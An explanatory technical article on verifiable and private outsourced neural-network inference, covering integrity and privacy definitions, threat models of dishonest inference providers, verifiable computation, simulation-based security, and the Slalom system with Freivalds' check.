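# Verifiable and private outsourcing of neural-network inference: what integrity, input privacy and model privacy mean, and which systems provide them

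## What a client hands over when a server runs the network

Outsourced inference means running a trained neural network on somebody else's computer. The client has an input and wants the network's output, and the server has the hardware and does most of the computing. Outsourcing is common because large networks need machines that few users own. For example, anyone may download the language model Kimi K3, but *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) that the model requires.

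Research on verifiable and private outsourcing looks for ways to use such a server without trusting it, and deals with three properties. Integrity means the client will almost never accept a wrong output. Input privacy means the server learns nothing about the input, and model privacy means whichever party does not own the network learns nothing about its parameters.

Suppose a clinic sends a chest scan x to a hosted classifier. The classifier is a neural network F, and its output y = F(x) is a probability of pneumonia. The clinic might also send a patient's notes to a hosted language model and ask for a referral letter, in which case x is the text of the request and y is the letter. In both cases the clinic sees only y and cannot tell from it what the server did with x.

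### What can go wrong

The server may return something other than F(x), most obviously to save money. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), an early system for checking neural networks run on an untrusted cloud, describes a "lazy" provider that saves computation by running a simpler, less accurate network. It also considers malware that deliberately alters results, for instance to let an intruder past a face-recognition check. Companies that sell language models by the request have the same incentive as the lazy provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing these services, explains that a provider can answer some requests with an older or smaller model while billing for the advertised one, and that the client cannot detect the substitution from any single response.

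*Ventor-QTest* (2026), another auditing method, defines five levels of provider behaviour. The mildest is an innocent deviation, in which an honest provider's software batches or rounds differently. The next three, in increasing severity, are serving a lower-precision copy without saying so, occasionally serving a badly altered copy from a pool of machines, and substituting a different model, possibly under a forged name. In the worst case, the provider tries to recognise audit queries and sends only those to the genuine model. The operator can also be a victim. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, outsiders replaced a hosted model for about 53 hours without changing its scores on capability tests.

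None of this concerns whether F classifies accurately. If the genuine network misreads the scan, the wrong diagnosis is still the correct value of F(x), and Ghodsi and colleagues say that their checks cannot catch such errors.

The clinic also hands over the scan itself. Ordinary encryption protects the scan in transit, but the server must decrypt it to run the network. The clinic then depends on the operator's promise not to read, keep or pass on what it received. Operators do not always keep that promise, and some lose the data to intruders. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) planted traceable fake secrets in two million prompts and found three breached providers. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, dropped three providers after the research, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The output needs the same protection as the input,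 because a referral letter discloses about as much as the notes behind it.

The model is also at risk, and it may be worth more than any single scan. If the clinic trained its own classifier and rents a computer to run it, the operator of that computer can copy the file. If the classifier belongs to the server, the clinic could send many scans and train an imitation on the answers. Proofs that the answers are correct can make this second kind of leak worse. In *Sable* (2026), the server proves that a language model's output is right, but every proof discloses a little about the weights, and a client could recover all of them by linear algebra from about 19,000 proofs. As built, the system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

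### Who owns the model

Which of these risks matter depends on who owns the network. In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which splits the work between trusted and untrusted hardware, the network may belong to the client, belong to the server, or be public.

Suppose the clinic owns the classifier. It knows every weight and could in principle compute F(x) itself, so the right answer is well defined. It can ask for integrity and for both the scan and the weights to be kept secret from the server. A software vendor that installs its own network on a customer's machine similarly wants to hide the weights from the machine that computes with them.

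In a commercial service, the server usually owns the network, so model privacy means hiding F from the client, who should learn nothing about it beyond what y reveals. Integrity is then harder to define, because the clinic does not know F. A server could pick a network after seeing the scan and truthfully say that it had evaluated "its model". Tramèr and Boneh observe that a proof about a secret network is meaningful only if the prover first commits to a specific network and then shows that it evaluated that one. Even then, the clinic learns only that the same network answers every time, and somebody still has to vouch that it is the advertised one.

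When a model's weights are public, there is no model privacy to protect, so only integrity and input privacy matter. The client also has an independent reference to check against, because anyone can download the model. In *Sable*, anyone can use the published files to recompute the short values that identify the model. The client must never take these values from the server, which could then choose what counts as correct. This setting suits a client that could store the model, or at least download it once, but could not run it at an acceptable speed.

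### What the server computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple steps. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input. The activations computed from the scan can reveal it, so a system that hides the scan has to hide them too.

Most of the computation is in the linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights. If the rows of the matrix are (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the activations are 3 and 4, the results are 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and 1·3 + 3·4 = 15. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes nearly 17 million multiplications. The convolutions in an image classifier are also linear.

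Between the linear layers are non-linear steps, which apply a fixed rule to the activations. A common one, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without such steps, the linear layers would reduce to a single matrix. Non-linear steps take little computation. Tramèr and Boneh measured them at about 1.5% of the total in VGG16, an image classifier, running on a single processor thread. But they are also the hardest steps to handle with cryptography, whereas matrix products have enough algebraic structure to be checked and disguised with little computation. Several designs therefore send the matrix products to the server and leave the non-linear steps to a party the client trusts, often the client itself.

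A language model runs through the chain many times to produce one answer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass, meaning one run through all the layers, gives a score to every possible next token. The server picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Merbaum and colleagues count 257 matrix products per pass, four in each of 64 layers and one at the end. Writing a 300-token referral letter therefore takes about 77,000 matrix products, nearly all of which depend on earlier results. If each product required a separate 10-millisecond exchange of messages between clinic and server, the exchanges alone would take almost 13 minutes.

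In this case, the notation y = F(x) also leaves unstated what x includes. Services often pick the next token partly at random, so there is only one correct output if the random choices count as part of the input. Many services also put hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's text. *Sable* requires the client to split its own text into tokens and to receive the full sequence, including the system prompt, because a proof about a longer sequence than the user's text proves a different statement.

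### Arithmetic in a finite field

Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on details such as the order of the additions. Merbaum and colleagues point out that results from a laptop and a datacentre GPU will generally differ in the last digits. An honest server could therefore fail a test for exact equality. A test with some tolerance would let the honest server pass, but it would also let a dishonest one alter the result within that tolerance.

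Many systems avoid the problem by computing in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with every sum and product replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6. Because p is prime, division works too. For example, 5 × 3 = 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 3. Nothing needs rounding, and any two machines get exactly the same result. A finite field also makes it easy to hide a number. If the clinic takes its 5 and adds a whole number chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 6, the remainder is equally likely to be any of the seven values, so it reveals nothing about the 5 to the server.

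A network's weights and activations must be rounded to whole numbers, a step called quantization, before they can be represented in the field. *Slalom* multiplies them by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds, so a weight of 0.73 becomes 187. The prime must be large enough for every value that arises, or results will wrap around, as 9 became 2 above. Tramèr and Boneh used p = 2²⁴ − 3 and lost less than 0.5% in accuracy on the networks they tested. Merbaum and colleagues use a 31-bit prime for much larger language models. A guarantee about the quantized network does not extend to the floating-point original.

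Non-linear steps are harder to handle, because a rule like "replace negatives with zero" is not a sum or a product. Ghodsi and colleagues limited their work to networks whose hidden layers square their inputs instead.

### The tools

A commitment is a short value that a party publishes to fix some data, such as a model's weights, without publishing the data. The party cannot later pass off different data as the original, and if the commitment is hiding, the value reveals nothing about the data. Some commitments let the party open, or reveal, only part of the data. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to the intermediate values of a whole inference and then opens only a few of them, along randomly sampled paths from output to input.

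A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A typical statement is "the network behind this commitment gives y on input x", which lets the clinic check an answer from a model it is not allowed to see. According to Merbaum and colleagues, generating a proof can take orders of magnitude more work than the original computation. A proof can also be convincing without being zero-knowledge, as in *SafetyNets*, where the client already knows the weights.

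Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without the key. For example, the server can turn encryptions of 3 and 4 into an encryption of 7. With a more powerful scheme, it can evaluate much of a network this way and return an encrypted diagnosis that only the clinic can read. Encryption alone does not show that the server evaluated the right network, and the fully general form of homomorphic encryption is far slower than ordinary inference.

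In multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result without revealing their own data to each other. One common technique splits a number into random shares. For example, the clinic could split 5 into 6 and 6, which add up to 5 modulo 7, and give one share to each of two servers. Neither server learns anything about the number from its own share, but the two can recover it if they combine their shares.

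A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from whoever runs the machine. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. As Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, the client can check the attestation before sending a prompt, which is encrypted so that only the code in the TEE can read it. This is much faster than cryptographic methods, but the client has to trust both the chip's manufacturer and the attested code. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder who exploited a flaw in the company's inference software could have observed requests even in the mode that uses TEEs.

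### Semi-honest and malicious parties

Each guarantee holds against a particular kind of opponent. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it sees. A semi-honest server runs the right network for the clinic, but it also stores and studies everything that passes through it. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by running another network, sending false values, or stopping halfway.

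By definition, a semi-honest server never returns a wrong answer, so an integrity guarantee matters only against a malicious server. The lazy provider counts as malicious in this sense, even though it means the clinic no harm and only wants to save on computing.

Privacy has to be judged against both semi-honest and malicious opponents, because a protocol that is safe against one may fail against the other. It might hide the scan perfectly from a server that follows the rules but leak part of it to a server that sends malformed messages and watches how the clinic's software reacts. Clients can also be either kind. A clinic that sends only real scans and later studies the replies is semi-honest, while a competitor that departs from the protocol to extract the weights of a rented classifier is malicious. A service designed only for semi-honest clients may reveal its model to such a competitor.

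## The guarantees written as definitions

To prove or refute a promise that the clinic will "almost never" accept a wrong diagnosis, we need to know how often "almost never" is and which servers the promise covers. In an appendix to *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh give definitions for outsourced neural networks that specify both, starting with the simplest case, in which the client and the server both know the network F.

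### An offline step and an online step

An outsourcing scheme has two parts. The client runs Preproc before any input exists:

st ← Preproc(F, 1^λ)

The arrow means that the algorithm on the right produces the value on the left. The state st is whatever the client prepares in advance, such as keys or precomputed values that speed up later work. The security parameter λ sets the strength of the cryptography, roughly the length of the keys. By convention it is written as 1^λ, a string of λ ones, so that the algorithms can run for a time polynomial in λ.

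When an input x arrives, the client C and the server S run the online protocol:

y or ⊥ ← Outsource⟨C(F, x, st), S(F)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an exchange of messages in which each party starts with the values in its own parentheses. At the end, the client either outputs a value y or aborts, written ⊥. The clinic might run Preproc overnight and Outsource when the patient's scan comes in. After an abort, its software shows no probability of pneumonia.

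Correctness concerns an honest run. For every F and every x, if both parties follow the protocol,

Outsource⟨C(F, x, st), S(F)⟩ = F(x).

An honest server therefore never triggers an abort. Without this condition, a useless client that always aborts would satisfy every security property below.

For the security properties, an adversary A takes the server's place. A may be any program, with random choices if it likes, that runs in polynomial time. Let ỹ be the client's output after talking to A. The scheme has t-integrity if, for every F, x and A,

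Pr[ỹ ≠ ⊥ and ỹ ≠ F(x)] < t.

Whatever the server does, the chance that a wrong diagnosis appears on the clinic's screen is below t. The probability is over the two parties' random choices, not over scans, so the bound holds for every scan, including the one that makes cheating easiest. An abort never counts as a violation.

Input privacy compares two runs. Let View(F, x) be everything A sees when the client's input is x, meaning all the messages it receives and its own random choices. The scheme has input privacy if, for every F and A and every pair of inputs x and x′,

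View(F, x) ≈ View(F, x′).

The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability. If a coin toss decides which of the two views an efficient program receives, the program can guess which one it got with probability only negligibly above one half. A quantity is negligible if, for every power c, it eventually falls below 1/λ^c as λ grows, so 2^(−λ) is negligible and 1/λ¹⁰ is not. The requirement covers every pair of scans, so even if the server chose one scan of a healthy chest and one with obvious pneumonia, it could not tell which of them the clinic had sent.

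Efficiency rules out a client that ignores the server and runs F itself, since that client would have perfect integrity and perfect privacy:

online work of C < work of computing F(x).

Only online work counts here, so Preproc may take far more work than one evaluation of F. If it takes as much work as 100 evaluations, and each scan then takes the clinic a tenth of the work of an evaluation, the clinic saves work overall from the 112th scan onward. A scheme that needs fresh precomputation for every input never saves work overall, but it can still be useful if it moves the work to a less busy time. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter requirement for a trusted machine that hands most of a model's work to an untrusted one. It defines a protocol as efficient if the trusted machine does at most a small fraction, say a tenth, of the work it would need to do alone.

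When the client owns the network, the server does not receive F at the start, and model privacy against the server takes the same shape as input privacy. For every A, every x, and any two networks F and F′ from the same family, such as all networks of a given size,

View(F, x) ≈ View(F′, x).

The server cannot tell the clinic's trained classifier from one with random weights. *Slalom* lacks this property because its server needs the weights to do its share of the computation. Model privacy against the client requires more than a comparison of views and is defined later.

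Neither input privacy nor integrity implies the other. Suppose the clinic publishes an encryption key and sends its scan encrypted under it. The server can ignore the scan, encrypt 0.02 under the same key, and send that back. The server sees exactly what it would have seen in an honest run, so the scan stays private, but the clinic reads a 2% probability of pneumonia that has nothing to do with the patient. A client can also have integrity without privacy if it sends its scan unencrypted and still checks the answer.

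### Verifiable computation

These definitions follow a form that Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno introduced in 2010, before its use for neural networks. They called it verifiable computation and meant it for weak devices that outsource an arbitrary function. Fiore (2024), in slides for a talk on outsourced data, credits them and a 2012 successor with a scheme of four algorithms. KeyGen prepares keys for a function F, ProbGen encodes an input x, the server runs Compute on the encoding, and the client runs Verify on the result. In the neural-network definitions, Preproc corresponds to KeyGen, and Outsource combines the other three into one interactive protocol. This change matters for speed because the client and server can exchange messages at every layer of a network, whereas the older form allows one message each way.

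The successor is by Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* (2012), and it states security as a game played by a malicious server:

1. KeyGen runs on F, and the server receives the keys.
2. The server picks the input x on which it would most like to cheat.
3. ProbGen encodes x, and the server receives the encoding and the key for verifying the answer.
4. The server returns whatever it likes, and Verify turns this into a value y or ⊥.
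5. The server wins if y ≠ ⊥ and y ≠ F(x).

The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time server wins with negligible probability. Cryptographers call this a game-based definition, and the definitions of t-integrity and input privacy are also game-based.

In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the input is any fixed x, chosen without regard to the keys. In the game, the server chooses x after seeing the keys, which is a harder test. Parno and colleagues use the term "selective security" for a weaker guarantee, in which the server must choose x before it sees the public key. The order matters for language models because a server that writes one reply has some influence over what the client asks next.

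The 2012 paper also measures the client's work over many uses. ProbGen and Verify together must take less work than computing F, while KeyGen may take any amount polynomial in the size of F, because the client runs it only once.

### Accepted and wrong

The word "and" in the formula for t-integrity is essential. It is tempting to promise the clinic something that sounds more useful, namely that an answer it has accepted is almost certainly right. As a formula, that promise would be

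Pr[ỹ ≠ F(x) | ỹ ≠ ⊥] ≤ t,

where the bar means "given that". This is a conditional probability, computed only over the runs in which the client accepts.

No protocol with an imperfect check can provide this guarantee. Suppose a server always cheats, and the check passes a wrong answer once in a trillion runs. The clinic aborts in nearly every run, but whenever it accepts, the answer is wrong, because this server never sends a right one. The conditional probability that an answer is wrong, given that the clinic accepts it, is therefore 1, however good the check is. The joint probability that the clinic accepts and the answer is wrong is one in a trillion. A check that never errs avoids the problem only because the clinic never accepts an answer from this server, so the conditional probability is undefined.

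Some papers nonetheless use the conditional form, the probability of a wrong output given no abort. Tramèr and Boneh define t-integrity by the joint event, but their proof of *Slalom*'s security begins by setting out to bound the conditional probability. Jain and colleagues use the conditional form in the definition of t-integrity itself and again in the proof of their main theorem on malicious servers. Their protocol fails that definition if it is read literally, because an untrusted machine that always falsifies the last layer makes the conditional probability equal to 1.

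The slip does not harm either protocol. Both proofs bound the chance that a wrong result for one layer passes its check, then add these chances over the layers. This proves the joint bound, and the numbers in both papers are valid for it. Replacing the bar with "and" corrects the slip.

Part of the confusion comes from a third quantity. The soundness error of a check is the probability that it accepts, given that the answer is wrong. Designers calculate this number, because it depends only on the check. The probability that the answer is wrong, given that the check accepted, also depends on how often the server cheats. Let q be the client's prior probability that the server sends a wrong answer, and let ε be the soundness error. An honest answer always passes, so Bayes' rule gives

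Pr[wrong | accepted] = qε / (qε + 1 − q).

If a network has 50 layers and each layer's check has a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the level Tramèr and Boneh aim for, summing over the layers bounds the whole network's error at 50/2⁴⁰, or about 4.5 in 10¹¹. With ε at that value, the two probabilities compare as follows.

| Prior chance that the server cheats | Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Chance that an accepted answer is wrong |
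|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Certain | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |

The middle column never exceeds ε, so a designer can guarantee this bound without knowing anything about the server. The right-hand column is what the clinic would like to know when it reads an answer. If the server is as likely to be honest as not, this value is about ε. It becomes large only when the clinic is already nearly sure that the server cheats, in which case the clinic should not be using it.

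The difference matters for software that retries after an abort, because ignoring this evidence about the server weakens the guarantee. If the clinic's program resends the scan after each abort, for up to r attempts in all, the chance of ending with a wrong answer rises to as much as r·t. If it retries without limit, a server that always cheats will eventually succeed. In the example, this takes about 22 billion attempts on average, or roughly eight months at one attempt per millisecond.

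### Errors over many queries

A bound for one query says little about a service that answers millions. The usual tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Over N queries,

Pr[at least one wrong answer accepted] ≤ N·t.

For t = 50/2⁴⁰ and a billion queries, this comes to 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 4.5%. A large service therefore faces a noticeable risk, even though the risk for one scan is tiny.

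The error bounds also add up within a single answer. The 300-token referral letter from the earlier example takes about 77,000 matrix products. If each product had its own check with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the bound would be about 7 in 10⁸ for the letter and about 7% for a million such letters. A soundness error is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer states whether it applies to one matrix product, one forward pass or a whole reply.

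Lowering the error bound takes little extra computation. The error probabilities of independent checks multiply, so doubling the number of repetitions reduces the error probability per layer from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁰. The bound for a billion queries to the 50-layer network then drops from 4.5% to about 4 in 10¹⁴.

The 4.5% is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a server cheats a billion times and that clients keep using it after nearly a billion aborts. If a single client leaves for good at its first abort, the first wrong answer either passes, with probability at most ε, or makes the client leave. The chance that the client ever accepts a wrong answer is therefore at most ε, however many queries it makes. The larger bound matters when clients carry on after aborts, or when a great many clients use one server and do not tell each other about failures.

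All of this assumes that the bound for each query holds regardless of what happened in earlier queries. Fresh randomness for every check guarantees this, but if the client reuses a secret check key, the key can leak through the pattern of acceptances.

The privacy guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Merbaum and colleagues note that, over q queries, an observer's advantage in telling two sets of inputs apart is at most q times the advantage for one query. If the advantage for one query is negligible, this bound is still negligible for any realistic q.

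### How much computing power the server has

Tramèr and Boneh's definition of integrity covers servers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call this computational soundness. It leaves open the possibility that convincing wrong answers exist, provided that no feasible computation finds them. The definition in *Maverick* covers servers with unlimited computing power:

Pr[y ≠ Mx and the check accepts] < negl(κ),

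for every matrix M, every vector x and every server, where κ is a parameter for statistical errors. This is statistical soundness. As Merbaum and colleagues explain it, no input and output exist that would fool the check with more than negligible probability over the client's random choices. The formula has the "and" in the right place.

The scheme of Parno and colleagues is a clear example of computational soundness. For a function F with a yes-or-no answer, the client encrypts two random messages under the input x. The server can decrypt one only if F(x) = 1 and the other only if F(x) = 0, and it proves its answer by returning the message it decrypted. The client checks this message against g(m), where m is the original message and g is a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A server with unlimited computing power could invert g, recover the message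 it should not be able to decrypt, and prove the wrong answer.

The distinction affects how large an error is tolerable. A statistical error of 2⁻⁴⁰ applies to each attempt, and a faster computer does not improve the server's odds. Each attempt also requires the client to take part, and each failure exposes the server. If the server can test forgeries in private, an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ means it can expect to succeed after about a trillion attempts, which ordinary hardware can make. A server can do this when it produces proofs on its own, without a random challenge from the client, so designers of such proofs usually aim for an error closer to 2⁻¹²⁸.

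Privacy also has to last longer than integrity. If somebody breaks the assumption behind a proof next year, the answers the clinic checked this year are still right, because the server would have had to cheat when it produced them. But a server can store encrypted scans for decades and read them once the encryption fails. *Maverick* combines statistical soundness with privacy that depends on a computational assumption, so the property that has to last longer has the weaker guarantee.

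### Who may see the verification key

In the original 2010 form, KeyGen produces a secret key, and ProbGen uses it to make a secret value for checking the answer. The server must see neither. Parno and colleagues made both public and gave the example of a clinic. A doctor runs KeyGen once, which takes a lot of computation. Lab assistants can then use the public key to submit patients' data without involving the doctor (public delegation), and patients can check the results (public verification).

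Public keys also remove a weakness that the paper calls the rejection problem. When the client checks answers with a long-term secret, each decision to accept or reject depends on that secret. A server that sees enough of these decisions can learn how to pass the check with wrong answers, and there are concrete attacks on several earlier schemes. When verification uses only a public key and fresh randomness for each query, the outcome of one query does not help the server cheat on another. *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro, 2014) instead strengthens the definition to cover servers that learn whether the client accepted.

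A server will sometimes find out that a clinic rejected its answer, because the clinic will probably resend the scan, complain or stop paying.

In the scheme of Parno and colleagues, the keys are public, but everyone who submits data or checks results has to trust whoever ran KeyGen. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this with what they call transparent preprocessing. Its output contains no secret, and anyone can recompute it from the public weights. One party can therefore publish the output for all clients, and a client that trusts nobody can validate it once, using about as much computation as it took to produce.

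### Simulation and the ideal trusted party

A scheme that combines a sound check with good encryption can still leak information about the input. Suppose the clinic encrypts its scan pixel by pixel under a public key, and its software reliably detects any wrong diagnosis. The server replaces one encrypted pixel with a fresh encryption of zero and otherwise computes honestly. The clinic accepts the result if that pixel was already zero and aborts if it was bright enough to affect the diagnosis, so a server that sees which happened learns something about the pixel.

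This scheme satisfies the formula for t-integrity because the clinic accepts no wrong answer. It also satisfies the formula for input privacy because the server receives only encrypted messages, which look the same for every scan. But a server that notices the abort learns something about a pixel, and it can repeat the attack on other pixels.

The other style of definition avoids such gaps by describing a perfect service and comparing the protocol with it. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (2000) gives a general version, in which running a secure protocol is "just as good" as handing all inputs to a trusted party. In an ideal process for outsourced inference, the clinic might give its scan to a trusted party that knows F. The server would see only the size of the scan and decide whether the service goes ahead. The trusted party would then give the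 clinic either F(x) or ⊥.

No such party exists, and the definition does not need one. It requires that for every adversary A in the real protocol there is an efficient program Sim, called a simulator, that takes the server's place in the ideal process and produces the same overall result for every x:

(view of A, client's output) ≈ (output of Sim, client's output in the ideal process).

If a protocol meets this definition, a server that attacks it can achieve nothing that it couldn't also achieve in the ideal process, where the worst it can do is refuse service. The definition guarantees privacy because the simulator never sees x, so if it can convincingly imitate the server's view, that view reveals nothing about x. It also guarantees integrity because the client in the ideal process outputs only F(x) or ⊥, so the real client must almost never output anything else.

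It also catches the attack on the pixel, in which the clinic always aborts for one scan and never for another. A simulator must decide whether to abort without knowing the scan, so it cannot match both cases. Merbaum and colleagues prevent this leak for a single matrix product by running the check on the masked input and the masked result. The server already knows both, so it learns nothing about the underlying input from the outcome.

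When privacy is the only concern, the simulation and indistinguishability definitions are often equivalent. If a simulator can imitate the server's view without x, then the views for x and x′ both resemble the simulator's output, and so resemble each other. Conversely, if the views for all inputs look alike, a simulator can imitate them by running the client's program on a blank scan.

The simulator receives exactly what the definition allows the server to learn. In *Maverick*'s definition of client privacy for a single product, it gets the security parameters and the public matrix, so even the result of the multiplication has to be secret. In *SLIP-SEC*, it gets the input x, the output F(x), and the part of the model that the untrusted machine already holds, so the definition protects only the rest of the model. Comparing the machine's views for two arbitrary models would not work in that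 setting, because the machine learns the output and two different models usually give different outputs.

Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, identifies simulation as the basis of zero-knowledge proofs, multi-party computation and the standard definition of secure encryption. In a zero-knowledge proof, a simulator that doesn't know the secret can produce a convincing imitation of the proof, so the real proof reveals nothing about the secret.

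The other benefit of simulation is composition, which means building a large protocol out of smaller ones. A designer can assume that a trusted party multiplies the matrices, prove the whole inference system secure, and then replace the trusted party with a real protocol for matrix multiplication. Canetti proved that security survives this replacement. His definition was the first for adversaries with limited computing power to come with such a proof. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2013) extends the result to protocols that run alongside other protocols in any context. There is no general theorem of this kind for properties stated as separate games, so the designer has to argue each combination anew. Adding up errors over layers is one such argument, and it works only because the layers' errors combine in a simple way.

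### Why a secret network needs a commitment

A proof about a secret network is meaningful only if the server has committed to that network beforehand. Suppose the clinic receives an output of 0.02 with a valid zero-knowledge proof of the statement "there is a network F with F(x) = 0.02". The proof is worthless, however strong the cryptography, because the statement is true for every scan. The server only needs a network whose last layer has all its weights set to zero and an added constant that produces 0.02.

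Before it sees any input, the server therefore publishes a commitment

c = Com(F; r),

where r is a random number that it keeps secret. For each input x it returns y with a zero-knowledge proof that there are an F and an r such that c = Com(F; r) and y = F(x). The commitment must be binding, so that the server cannot find another network and random number that give the same c, and it must be hiding, which is what the random number is for. If c were a plain hash of the weights, a client who suspected that the "proprietary" classifier was really a free download could hash the download and compare.

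Model privacy against the client then has a definition by simulation. For every malicious client there is a simulator such that

view of the client ≈ Sim(c, x, y).

The client could have produced everything it sees from the commitment c, its own input and the output. Integrity is defined as before, except that F is now the network committed to in c.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* (Fiore, 2024) derives integrity from the soundness of the proof and the binding property of the commitment, and model privacy from zero knowledge and the commitment's hiding property. Fiore adds a goal called fairness, which means that every client goes through the same decision process. In his example, a server commits to weights W and then answers a particular client using different weights W′. Soundness and binding prevent this, because the server would have to prove that c, its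 commitment to W, is a commitment to W′.

Fairness in this sense depends on all clients using the same commitment c. If the server gives each client a separate commitment, it can use a different network for each one, and every proof will still verify. Tramèr and Boneh therefore require the server to convince the client that its output came from the same model as everyone else's. Clients need a way to compare commitments, such as a public page where the server posts c once.

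### What the definitions leave out

Every guarantee so far is relative to F, so none covers errors in the network's outputs when F is computed correctly. Fiore's goal of fairness likewise assumes the clients trust the model. The definitions also assume that F(x) is a single value, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not ensure.

These definitions do not ensure that the client gets an answer. A server that never replies satisfies t-integrity for every positive t. The ideal process for the clinic also allows the server to refuse, because a protocol with only one server cannot force it to answer. A clinic that depends on prompt results needs a second supplier or a contract with penalties.

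Model privacy against the client also doesn't stop the client from learning whatever can be inferred from the output y, or from training an imitation of the model on many outputs. Input privacy covers only the exchange itself, not what the client does afterwards. If the clinic sends a chest scan and then orders antibiotics through a system run by the same company, the company can guess the diagnosis without breaking any encryption.

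The definition of input privacy also leaves out lengths and timing. It requires the views to match for every x and x′, which is impossible if one is a short question, the other is a long medical history, and the client sends each at its natural length. The definition therefore only makes sense for inputs of equal size. Image classifiers usually meet this condition because every scan has the same number of pixels, but language models do not. If the server takes part in each forward pass of a language model, it can also count the tokens in the reply. Padding every prompt to 4,096 tokens would hide its length, but the server would then process about ten times as many tokens for a 400-token note.

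The definitions also leave out timing side channels, because a view consists of messages and not their arrival times. Tramèr and Boneh consider these a minor concern for the networks they study, since those networks perform the same operations whatever the input. Jain and colleagues assume a perfect channel, on which every message arrives unaltered, and leave protection against side channels, weak random numbers and attacks on the network connection to whoever builds the system.

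## A trusted processor that checks and masks the work of an untrusted GPU (Slalom, 2018)

Slalom meets the definitions of t-integrity and input privacy by having a TEE on the server's machine act as the client. The machine has an ordinary processor, which contains the TEE, and a much faster GPU with no protection. In the 2018 version, the TEE is an enclave, Intel's name for a protected area in its SGX technology. The clinic checks the enclave's attestation, opens an encrypted connection to it and sends the scan. The enclave then has the GPU compute the matrix products, and treats the GPU and everything else on the machine as a malicious server.

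A secure enclave could also run the whole network by itself, and the clinic would then have every guarantee it could ask for. Tramèr and Boneh use this arrangement as their baseline. Its drawback is speed: on MobileNet, a small image classifier, their enclave processed 16 images per second and their GPU 900. Slalom is worthwhile only if the enclave can disguise and check a matrix product in less time than it would need to compute it. General-purpose proofs and homomorphic encryption are far too slow for that, so Slalom uses two simpler tools, a random check and a random mask. For each linear layer with weights W and activations x,

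1. the enclave adds a mask to x and sends the result to the GPU,
2. the GPU multiplies what it received by W and sends back the product,
3. the enclave removes the mask and checks the product, aborting if the check fails,
4. the enclave applies the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer.

For VGG16 this exchange moves more than 50 MB per image, which is tolerable only because the two processors sit in the same machine.

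### Rounding the network to whole numbers

Both tools need exact arithmetic, so Slalom first converts the network to fixed-point numbers, which all keep the same number of binary digits after the point:

FP(a; l) = round(2^l · a), with l = 8.

The weight of 0.73 from the earlier example becomes 187, and an activation of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product, 59,840, contains the factor 256 twice, so the enclave divides it by 256 and rounds again. The result is 234, which represents 0.914, while the exact product is 0.9125. A layer's bias, the constant it adds to each sum, must have the same scale as the sum, so Slalom multiplies it by 2¹⁶ instead of 2⁸.

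The prime p = 2²⁴ − 3 = 16,777,213 suits the hardware. A single-precision floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, and Intel's processors had faster vector instructions for floating-point numbers than for integers. Negative numbers wrap around, so −5 becomes p − 5. But the small prime limits the range of values. Before the division, a sum carries a factor of 65,536, so the field covers a span of only about 256 on the original scale. The values in the image classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh tested stayed within that span.

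### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Let A, B and C be n × n matrices over a field, and let s be a vector whose entries are drawn independently and uniformly from a set S of field elements. The lemma says that if C ≠ AB, then

Pr[Cs = A(Bs)] ≤ 1/|S|.

For the proof, let D = C − AB. The check passes only if Ds = 0. Since D is not zero, it has a row d with some entry dⱼ ≠ 0. Once all the entries of s except sⱼ are drawn, the condition d·s = 0 becomes dⱼsⱼ = c with a known c, and exactly one field element solves it. The entry sⱼ takes that value with probability at most 1/|S|.

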